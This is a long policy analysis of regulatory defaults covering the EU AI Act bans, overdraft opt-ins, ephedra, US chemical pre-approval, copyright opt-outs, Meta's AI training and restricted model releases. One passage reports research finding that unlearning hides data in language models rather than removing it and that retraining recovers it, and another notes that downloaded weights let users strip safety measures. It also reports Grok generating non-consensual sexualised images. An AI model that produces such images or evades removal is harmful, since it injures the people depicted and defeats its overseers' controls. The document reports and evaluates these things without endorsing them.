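| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three kinds of search, and identification from recordings |

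Article 5 now also includes the ban on AI-made intimate images, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains.

The rule on predicting crime depends on the word "solely", as Article 22 does, so an officer who signs off each prediction raises the same problem as the employee who approves loan refusals. Legislators tried to close a similar gap in the ban on live face recognition. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before running the search.

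Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

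The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are ceilings, not standard penalties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a police force that breaks the ban on live face recognition may not face a fine.

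There have been few signs of enforcement. Fines under Article 5 became possible in August 2025. Countries also had to name the responsible authorities by that month, and several missed the deadline. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated a dispute over incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules, which suggests that no Article 5 case had attracted much attention in the 20 months since the bans began.

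In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed the police to identify participants by face recognition. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act, since attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes for which the Act lets police use real-time face recognition. Whether it did depended partly on whether the police would compare faces quickly enough for the search to count as real-time. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police then said that they would not act against participants.

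Fines add nothing to F if regulators cannot collect them, as the case of the American company Clearview AI shows. It collected billions of face images from the internet and sold searches to police forces, a practice that Article 5 now forbids. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million under the GDPR. Clearview has no office in the EU, and noyb complained in late 2025 that it had ignored the fines.

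### Bans without cases

Supporters of Article 5 can reply that a successful ban produces no cases. If investors won't fund a forbidden product and companies won't buy it, regulators have nobody to fine. The formula understates this effect, because a start-up that can't legally sell its only product in the EU loses far more than 7 per cent of its turnover.

One employer, for example, told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144. It would have been counted as a company without an audit, even though the law had changed what it did.

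But companies also drop products for other reasons. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, stopped analysing candidates' faces in early 2021, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw tools that inferred people's emotions. Both decisions came after public criticism and years before the AI Act's bans applied. A better test would be whether companies that sell emotion recognition in several countries withdrew it from EU workplaces in early 2025 but kept selling it elsewhere.

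Evidence from taxation suggests people obey rules much more when others can see what they do. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. It puts the figure at about 55 per cent for income that no one else reports, such as much of self-employed earnings. The same agency enforces the rules on both kinds of income, and it will never audit most of the taxpayers involved.

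By this reasoning, bans on products that companies have to advertise are the most likely to work without enforcement cases. A firm that sells emotion recognition to employers needs a website and salespeople, so a competitor or a works council can notice and report it. A lender that lets software refuse applicants, and has an employee click "approve", doesn't have to advertise the practice. To find out whether lenders obey Article 22, regulators will have to choose some at random and ask for their review logs.

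## Exceptions and pre-approval: how a ban is opened

Under a default ban, a lender can legally keep using its software only if an exception applies. Legislators can exempt a class of uses by a general rule, let the affected person consent, or let an authority grant permission. The exceptions in Article 22 rest on general rules or consent, so none requires a regulator's approval.

| What lifts the ban | Who bears the cost | How it tends to fail |
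|---|---|---|
| A general rule | Legislators, who draft it once, and firms, which must work out whether they qualify | It frees harmful uses or leaves harmless ones banned |
| Consent | The firm that asks and the person who has to understand the question | People agree by mistake, or to be left alone |
| Permission | The applicant, the authority that checks the evidence, and the customers who wait | The authority is slow, approves the wrong things or shuts out small firms |

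### The American overdraft rule

When a customer tries to spend more than her account holds, her bank can decline the payment, or it can pay and charge an overdraft fee. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve banned banks from charging this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. The rule took effect in July 2010 for new accounts and in August for existing ones. An exception let banks keep charging for cheques and recurring payments without an opt-in. Customers had said they wanted banks to cover these payments, because they are often for rent or a mortgage and a bounced cheque usually costs a fee anyway.

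*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) shows how expensive overdraft credit was. A $27 fee for borrowing $20 for a week is an annual interest rate of more than 7,000 per cent. At banks that regulators studied in 2006, the 14 per cent of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90 per cent of the fees. Regulators hoped these customers would stay with the new default, as employees do when their company automatically enrols them in a pension plan. In one study of such plans, over 85 per cent of new employees took part, nearly double the earlier rate.

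The CFPB (2013) later collected figures from a group of large banks.

| Accounts | Share opted in |
|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2011 | 16.1% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22.3% |
| No overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 11.3% by the end of 2010 |
| More than ten overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 44.7% by the end of 2010 |

Only about one account in six had opted in, so the default seems to have held. But the customers who overdrew most, whom regulators particularly wanted to protect, were four times as likely to opt in as those who never overdrew. Small banks may have pushed customers harder to opt in. A community bank association reported an opt-in rate of about 60 per cent among members that offered the choice.

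Fees for overdrafts and bounced payments in 2011 averaged $196 for accounts that had opted in and $28 for the rest. On these figures, the one in six accounts that had opted in produced more than half of the fees. The gap is partly because people who overdraw a lot were more likely to opt in. A fairer comparison is between heavy overdrafters who opted in and those who didn't, before and after the rule. Fees fell for both groups in the second half of 2010, but they fell by $347 more for those who had not opted in.

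Willis considers the rule a failure, and cites an estimate that banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15 per cent. Sarin (2018), in *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation*, says the rule limited that revenue. The CFPB's figures support a view between these two. More than half of the heaviest overdrafters kept the rule's protection and saved a lot of money, while the rest went on paying.

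Some of those who opted in may have chosen well. The Mercatus Center's *CFPB Study of Overdraft Program* argues that regulators must consider the access to credit that overdrafts provide before concluding that customers are harmed. A driver who needs gas and has no money in the account might gladly pay a $27 fee. But according to Willis, bank records show that most people had a cheaper source of money available on the day they overdrew.

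### How banks obtained consent

Banks made it very easy for customers to agree to overdraft protection. They posted stamped cards with a box to tick, put the question on cash machine screens and stationed employees beside the machines. They phoned customers who often overdrew. Some made customers click yes or no before they could use online banking. Before the rule took effect, banks also urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which made agreeing look like keeping things as they were.

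In surveys that Willis cites, almost half of people who had opted in said they did so partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed. Nearly two thirds wanted to avoid bouncing cheques, which the rule did not affect. The general exception for cheques may have been sensible, but it made the consent question harder to understand. More than half of those who had recently paid a fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to it.

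Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to hold when firms oppose it and have access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment worked because employers, pension providers and most employees all gained from it. An online lender asking for consent to automated decisions is much more like a bank offering overdrafts. The lender wants the applicant to agree and designs the consent form, while the applicant is thinking about the loan.

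Legislators can regulate how firms ask for consent, for instance by imposing a waiting period or requiring an independent intermediary. Willis warns that rules strong enough to work would also restrict the free choice that a default is supposed to preserve. A few banks in the CFPB's study used a less drastic method. They asked for consent at their own cash machines each time a withdrawal would overdraw the account, so the customer knew what she was agreeing to and when she would pay for it.

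A consent exception also needs someone to check that the consent exists. In 2020 the CFPB ordered TD Bank to repay an estimated $97 million to about 1.42 million customers, pay a $25 million penalty and stop using pre-marked consent notices. In September 2024 the CFPB issued guidance against "phantom opt-ins", in which a bank claims to have consent but has no proof. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

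Gandel and Gillison (2026) report in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* that overdraft fees were $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Economists told them that the rise might mean households are short of money. The consumer group NCLC had already blamed an upward trend in fees on the end of federal pressure. The totals don't show whether either explanation is right, or how many people now opt in.

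### Medicines and supplements

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces opposite defaults for medicines and dietary supplements. Since 1962, a company has had to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, a company can generally sell a supplement without approval, and the FDA has to prove that it is dangerous before removing it.

Ephedra, a plant extract containing stimulants, was a popular supplement for losing weight. A list of documents from the FDA shows how slowly the agency moved against it:

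- **September 1994:** the FDA described illnesses among users in a medical bulletin.
- **February 1995:** it warned consumers about one product.
- **June 1997:** it proposed safety measures, and it withdrew much of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors criticised the evidence.
- **February 2003:** it asked for new comments, shortly after a professional baseball player who had taken ephedra died.
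- **December 2003:** it announced a ban and, as Nutraceuticals World (2004) reported, wrote to more than 60 companies.
- **February 2004:** it published the final rule.
- **April 2004:** the ban took effect, after a court declined to block it immediately at the request of two manufacturers.

SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Ephedra Banned, Other Supplements to Follow?* (2004) reports that the final rule ran to 363 pages. The FDA based its case on showing that ephedra's risks outweighed its benefits. The sellers held some of the best evidence. In 2002 one of the largest, Metabolife, gave the FDA more than 13,000 customer health complaints, after telling the agency years earlier that it knew of no serious cases. No law then required supplement makers to report such complaints.

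If ephedra had needed approval, its makers would have had to pay for trials before selling it. That doesn't mean every supplement should need approval, since most are milder than ephedra and few makers of vitamin tablets could afford the trials that a new medicine requires.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

US chemicals law is a cleaner comparison because Congress changed the default for the same kind of product. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA didn't object in time, the company could go ahead. Since 22 June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical's risk before the company can start.

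Before the change, EPA made a finding in only about a fifth of cases and "dropped" the rest from review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows that companies had filed 40,151 full notices by then. EPA had restricted about 8 per cent of these chemicals through 1,729 consent orders and 1,557 separate rules on new uses. Companies had withdrawn another 2,082 notices when they faced action.

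The EPA completed 2,267 reviews under the new default between June 2016 and April 2025.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |
| Forbidden, at least until further tests | 23 | 1% |

The EPA thus forbids very little under either default, and in 2024 a court cancelled nine of the 23 prohibitions. Restrictions changed much more, rising from about 8 per cent of notices to 44 per cent of completed reviews. Either the old default let many risky chemicals through unrestricted, or the new one burdens many harmless ones. The counts alone can't show which, because nobody tested most of the chemicals that the EPA dropped.

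Results also varied widely under the same statute. The EPA cleared 66 per cent of notices without restrictions in the 2019 fiscal year and 14 per cent in 2023. The change of administration between those years probably mattered more than any difference in the chemicals.

Delay has been the main drawback. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, says that 416 of 453 pending chemicals are past the 90-day deadline and that 307 have been pending for more than a year. The agency isn't responsible for all of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

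Companies reported starting production of about 400 new chemicals a year between 2010 and 2014, but only about 110 a year between 2022 and 2024. HuffPost's *Trump's EPA Actually Seems To Be Doing A Pretty Good Job* suggests that applications fell partly because companies stopped submitting chemicals they never planned to sell, but that can't explain the fall in production. Production starts had already dropped to 267 in 2015, though, so the new law is probably not the only cause.

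Companies can apply for an exemption, a lighter route to approval, for chemicals they make in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Applications for this and similar exemptions make up more than half of the total, and the EPA has granted 79 per cent of those it has finished reviewing since 2016.

Requiring a finding also gives outsiders a decision to challenge in court, which they often lacked when the EPA let the 90 days run out. Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, reports that two organisations sued the agency in August over its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors.

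The EU chose a design between the two American ones. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must first register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete, but it doesn't have to find the substance safe before sales begin. This avoids a queue for approval and makes companies pay for the evidence. It also lets poor evidence through. When the agency examined files in depth, it often found that important information was missing.

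### Admitting harm and blocking benefit

An authority can make two errors, admitting something harmful or blocking something useful. Reviewing a product before release is better than waiting for complaints when

p × H × d > (1 − p) × B × r

where p is the chance that the product is harmful, H is the harm it would do each year, d is the number of years people would need to discover and stop the harm, B is the yearly benefit of a sound product and r is the length of the review in years. The formula assumes that the review always gets the answer right.

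Suppose a new credit-scoring system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. A faulty system would cost borrowers £50 million a year, and a sound one would benefit them by £10 million. A one-year review blocks £9 million of expected benefit, while releasing the system at once causes £5 million of expected harm for each year that a fault goes uncorrected. The review is worthwhile if people would need more than about 1.8 years to stop a faulty system. Stopping ephedra took almost ten years from the FDA's first bulletin. But the review is harder to justify if it takes as long as many of the EPA's do, because a longer review blocks more benefit.

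Medicines provide evidence of both errors, allowing harmful products and blocking useful ones. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better data. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new medicines had fallen by more than half after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness. Critics replied that it had also fallen in other countries, so American law could not explain all of the decline.

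From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers, and reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that they lost at most 56,000 to medicines that were later withdrawn. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that medicines approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Paying for more reviewers therefore looks like a better remedy for delay than a deadline alone.

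Approval can also shield a firm from competition. American pharmacies had long sold colchicine, an old gout remedy, without formal approval, for about nine cents a pill. In 2009 the FDA approved one company's version and gave it temporary exclusive rights in return for new trials, which showed that a lower dose worked as well with fewer side effects. The agency then ordered competitors off the market, and the price rose to almost five dollars a pill.

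Pre-approval may burden small firms most. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, Ariel Stern found that the first company in a new category waited about seven months longer for approval than the second, and that small firms were less likely to go first. Waits were shorter where the FDA had published clear guidelines. An AI regulator could help new lenders by publishing the tests it expects them to pass.

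### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pre-approval suits products that the maker can test and the user can't, such as a pill that might slowly damage the heart. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposed licence for high-risk AI relies on the same reasoning.

But a pill stays the same after approval, while a lender may retrain its software every month. Reviewing every new version would leave borrowers with known faults while the lender waited, but without any further review, the approval would soon cover software that nobody had checked. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets a maker describe planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application, and then introduce them without applying again. This works less well for a lender that builds on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model in ways the lender did not plan.

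Lending software is also harder to test than a medicine. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. A regulator could require lenders to accept a small random sample of the people they would normally refuse, but they would lose money on some of those loans.

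The supplement and chemical cases also differ from a right of objection because the objector was a government agency with its own scientists and lawyers. Even so, the FDA took almost ten years to ban ephedra, and the EPA let most chemicals pass without a finding. A refused borrower has far fewer resources. Her task is smaller, since she only has to show that the lender got her own case wrong, while the FDA had to prove that ephedra was dangerous in general. But if she succeeds, the lender may correct only her case, as Australia's welfare department did under Robodebt.

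## Harms that cannot be undone and harms to third parties

If a lender wrongly refuses a borrower, a right to object can help her because the lender can still lend her the money later. The right helps less when a harm can't be undone or falls on a third party. A developer may train a model on a woman's old blog before she hears about it and objects, and the training can't be reversed. A stranger may use an app to make a fake nude picture of a woman who has never dealt with the company that sells the app, and nobody has made a decision about her that she could challenge.

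In the earlier cost model, a harmed person objects with probability k, and an objection recovers her loss with probability s. After an irreversible step, s is zero, so a high uptake rate doesn't help. If there is no decision to object to, k is zero. In both cases she bears the whole loss, however easy the law makes it to object.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument for caution about irreversible steps. They considered a natural area that society could preserve or develop. Society can preserve the area this year and still develop it next year, but developing it now rules out preserving it later. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older use of the term. The argument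 holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on hospital letters and publish it for anyone to download. There is a 10 per cent chance that people could extract patients' secrets from it, which would do £200 million of harm. A year of testing would show whether they could. The model would bring £10 million of benefits in its first year and, if it is safe, £50 million after that.

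| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | | £0 |
| Publish now | £10m + 0.9 × £50m − 0.1 × £200m | £35m |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 0.9 × £50m | £45m |

Publishing now looks worthwhile to a company that compares it only with never publishing. But testing first is better still, because it avoids £20 million of expected harm and costs only the £10 million of first-year benefits. In general, waiting is better when

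p × H > b

where p is the chance of irreversible harm, H is the size of that harm and b is the benefit lost by waiting. If the harm in this example were £50 million instead of £200 million, the company should publish at once.

The result depends on the company learning something during the year. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting wastes £10 million, and tests can miss faults that appear only when many people use a product. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have helped doctors spot cancers earlier, some patients will die because of the delay.

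### What a trained model retains

Training a language model slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in response to each passage of text. Each person's data therefore affects many weights that other people's data also affects, and an engineer can't open the model and edit the text as they could in a file. Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce a passage almost word for word, especially one that appeared many times in its training data.

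The surest way to remove someone's data is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of pounds for a large model. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to stop it producing certain material, but tests suggest that they often hide the material without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models kept, on average, 21 per cent of the material these methods were meant to remove. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that saves memory. In the same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had undergone unlearning and retrained them on some of the supposedly removed facts. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other facts that were meant to be gone.

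The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, accepts in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It suggests measures to stop a model from memorising personal data or repeating it to users.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an article on a law firm's blog, objects that filtering a model's output leaves personal data in the weights. It argues that a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it has gone, but a developer can't do the same with what a model has learned about that person.

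If someone doesn't want strangers to find her address through an AI model, a filter that reliably blocks the address prevents most of the harm. The filter doesn't help if she objects to the model being trained on her data. It also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people who download them can run the model without the filter.

An objection made after training can still keep a person's data out of the next model. Developers replace their models often, so a late objection may have more effect over a few years, although copies of a published model can stay in use indefinitely.

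### Copyright opt-outs

EU copyright law gives authors a right of objection to AI training. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for "text and data mining" (analysing it by computer to find patterns) unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works on the internet, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

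Website owners usually express the reservation in a text file called robots.txt. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, is supposed to check this file first for which parts of the site it may copy. A newspaper can use the file to allow Google's search crawler and block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can usually copy the pages anyway. A newspaper that excludes crawlers by name may also not learn of a new one until after it has visited. Website owners control the file, so a photographer can't edit it on a customer's site that displays her pictures.

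A reservation of rights written in ordinary language may not count. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures in 2021 while building a large dataset for AI training. The terms on the website of the agency that carried the picture prohibited automated copying. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that software in 2021 could process such terms.

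Large websites do use the opt-out. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported on C4, a collection of web text from 2019 that many developers have used for training. They found that within a year, websites had closed off about 5 per cent of its text to AI crawlers, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. That is far higher than the share of American patients who object when insurers refuse to pay, probably because a big publisher has lawyers and technicians and needs to edit only one file. But developers who already had C4 could keep using their copies, so the restrictions mostly affected later collection.

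In November 2025, a Munich court held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not the copying of song lyrics that a model memorises during training. An appeal is pending. If the ruling stands, developers will need permission for memorised works even when nobody has opted out. The right of objection would then in effect become a default ban for the works a model is most likely to reproduce.

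Opt-outs from crawling also affect data protection. According to the EDPB, people can't reasonably expect AI developers to use their posts if the platform blocks crawlers and tells its users that it doesn't allow AI training. A developer that copies the posts anyway will find that harder to justify. The EDPB adds that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent.

### Britain's undecided copyright rule

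The UK has the opposite default. Its copyright law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if they are doing non-commercial research, so a company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

In December 2024 the British government proposed switching to an opt-out like the EU's. Of the people and organisations who answered its online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option. The respondents were not a representative sample, since artists and publishers had the strongest reasons to reply. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, which left the existing rule in place.

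That rule applies only to copying in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. On that view, a company could avoid the default ban protecting British authors by training its model in a country with looser rules and then selling it in Britain.

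### Meta's six-week window

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has carried out the most prominent European test of letting people object before AI is trained on their data. In June 2024 it told users that it would start training AI on their public posts on 26 June. Meta postponed the plan after regulators and consumer groups objected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which the board adopted in December.

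On 14 April 2025 Meta announced 27 May as the new start date for training AI on material that adult users had made public, such as comments, photos and posts in public groups. According to the law firm Loschelder (2025), users could object until 26 May. Someone who objected a week later could stop Meta from using her posts in future training, but could not remove them from a model already trained on them.

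A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked Cologne's higher regional court on 12 May to stop Meta from training AI models on user data. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training began, finding on a summary review that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. According to Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025), the court accepted that alternatives such as synthetic data would not have worked as well. It also noted that the data were already public, that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and that users had an effective right to object before training started.

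The court treated the chance to object as one reason the training was lawful, so the right helped Meta to use the data of people who never objected. Some of them were presumably content, but others had not seen the notice or did not understand it. People without Facebook accounts were in an even weaker position, because they could appear in a friend's public photo but Meta had no account through which to notify them.

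heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judgment is final but that the parties could still bring ordinary proceedings. These might have produced a fuller answer, since the Cologne judges noted that they could not refer questions to the CJEU in an urgent case. By then, however, Meta's model would already have learned from the posts. An injunction would have kept the choice open while a court examined the law properly, at the price of delaying Meta again. The judges had little reason to grant one, because they had found no likely breach.

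The earlier delay had set Meta back 11 months. Arnal complains in *AI at Risk in the EU* that, under broadly the same legal rules, British regulators quickly allowed Meta to train on public data, while the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that national authorities still had to interpret. But users gained something from the wait. According to the judgment, Meta adopted safeguards after consulting the Irish regulator, including the right to object and the removal of identifiers.

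### The Council's clause on AI training

Developers who want to rely on legitimate interests must currently pass a three-part test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the board adopted in final form on 10 November, a developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. The developer should carry out and record this assessment before it starts processing the data.

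The Digital Omnibus, the bill that would also amend Article 22, would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The right to object has changed in almost every draft.

| Draft | Clause on AI training | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Yes | Unconditional |
| Council, April 2026 | No | Article 21 as it stands |
| Leaked Council draft, September 2026 | Yes | No special right |
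| Council's negotiating position, October 2026 | Yes | A reference to Article 21 |

The Council of the EU lists the unconditional right to object among the safeguards in the Commission's version. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that member states explicitly opposed the new clause. By September they were considering it again. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from a federation of teachers' unions, complained that the leaked draft had removed the Commission's protections on objection and transparency, along with an exclusion for children.

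Under the October version, developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test remains because the clause refers to the article that contains it. Sensitive data, such as health records, may be in the training data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

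Supporters want the clause mainly for legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that doubt about the legal basis has held back European AI, and that the clause would confirm that large-scale training doesn't always need consent. Barczentewicz likewise thinks legislators had to settle questions the EDPB had deliberately left open. A start-up can't easily raise money for a model if a regulator in one country might forbid what another allows. Consent is also impractical for text from the open web, as the EDPB agrees, since a developer can't contact millions of strangers.

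The privacy group noyb opposes the clause, which its founder Max Schrems calls "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the clause would make AI processing automatically lawful, even when the data are decades old and come from people who were never the company's customers. It also says the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because people already have the right to object.

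The claim that processing would be automatically lawful goes too far if the balancing test remains. ETUCE more convincingly fears that a law expressly recognising AI development as a legitimate interest would lead regulators to presume in its favour when they apply the test.

On Article 21, noyb is right about any developer that relies on legitimate interests, as most do when they train on web data. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to object to cover AI processing on any legal basis. If that reading is correct, the clause would help some people who can't object today, such as customers whose data a company uses under a contract.

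The Commission's unconditional right would have been stronger than Article 21, which requires personal grounds and lets the developer override them. But even an unconditional objection comes too late if the person makes it after training. To prevent that, legislators would have to require notice and a waiting period before each major training run, roughly as Meta provided in 2025. The EDPB's July draft suggests something similar, a list on which people can object before a developer collects their data. Keeping the list would be voluntary and would help the developer pass the balancing test. To object, people would have to identify their accounts to every developer that keeps such a list, including developers that might never have collected their data. Reed Smith doesn't expect a final version of the draft before the end of 2026 (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*).

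### AI-made intimate images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Based on a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The women in these pictures had not used Grok, and no company had made a decision about them in the sense of Article 22. The person who asked for the image was usually the only one who knew about it until it spread. A victim who found out could ask a platform to remove the image, and since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. But thousands of people can save a picture in that time, and the victim must then find each new copy and complain again. Removal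 also doesn't undo the harm if her colleagues have already seen the picture. Supporters of a ban therefore wanted the law to apply to the software itself, before anyone used it.

The EU did this by amending the AI Act. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. It covers child sexual abuse material, and images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity without consent. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out three ways to break it:

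- A company puts an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such material.
- A company puts a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.
- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system, uses it to create such material.

An app that advertises its ability to remove clothes from photos breaks the first rule. The second rule matters more for general image generators, which are made for other purposes. Their makers must take reasonable measures against misuse, but they don't have to make it impossible. A company can test those measures before release, whereas a victim can do nothing until the image exists. The rule therefore puts the duty on a few companies instead of on a very large number of potential victims.

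An adult can lift the ban on an image of herself by consenting to it, but nobody can consent to child sexual abuse material, so that part of the ban is an inalienability rule.

The ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Such cases fall to criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share such images publicly.

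The ban may also block harmless images. A company that fears a large fine might stop its software from producing any nudity, including drawings for a breast cancer leaflet. How often this happens will depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable". A company that publishes its model's weights will find it harder to comply, because users can remove the safety measures after downloading the weights. It would have to prevent the misuse through training, for example by leaving nude pictures out of the training data.

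### Holding back a dangerous model

The same problem arises with AI that can break into computers. If criminals use a model to steal patient records from a hospital, no one can make those records secret again. The patients have never used the model and had no chance to object to its release.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This was a default ban with a list of exceptions, imposed by a company instead of a legislature.

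The research institute Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. These findings support Anthropic's concern about attackers more than the idea that the selected organisations gained a great deal, because defenders mainly need to find their flaws before someone else does.

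On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This narrower restriction replaced the complete one, which had lasted about two months. Anthropic gave up two months of sales to gain time for repairs and for work on safeguards. It could not have tightened its policy so easily after publishing the weights. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, or change the model's safeguards, at any time, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

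One objection is that a restriction on hacking also stops people who want to protect themselves. The volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of free software may need the model as much as a large bank does, but are less likely to be on the list of organisations given access. Anthropic chose those organisations itself, and the ones it left out had no legal right to appeal. A safeguard may also block a security researcher who asks the same question as a criminal.

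Rival developers also limit how much one company's restraint can achieve. If competitors were following the trend that Epoch AI described, they would have matched Mythos after about seven months, so restraint by one company could have delayed matters by at most that long. Such a delay could still be worthwhile if people use it to repair flaws, but otherwise it achieves very little. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and 100 of them install the repair each month. After seven months, an attacker with an equally capable model would find 300 vulnerable organisations instead of 1,000.

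### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The statement proposes a default ban, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who laid the foundations of modern AI. The statement has no legal force.

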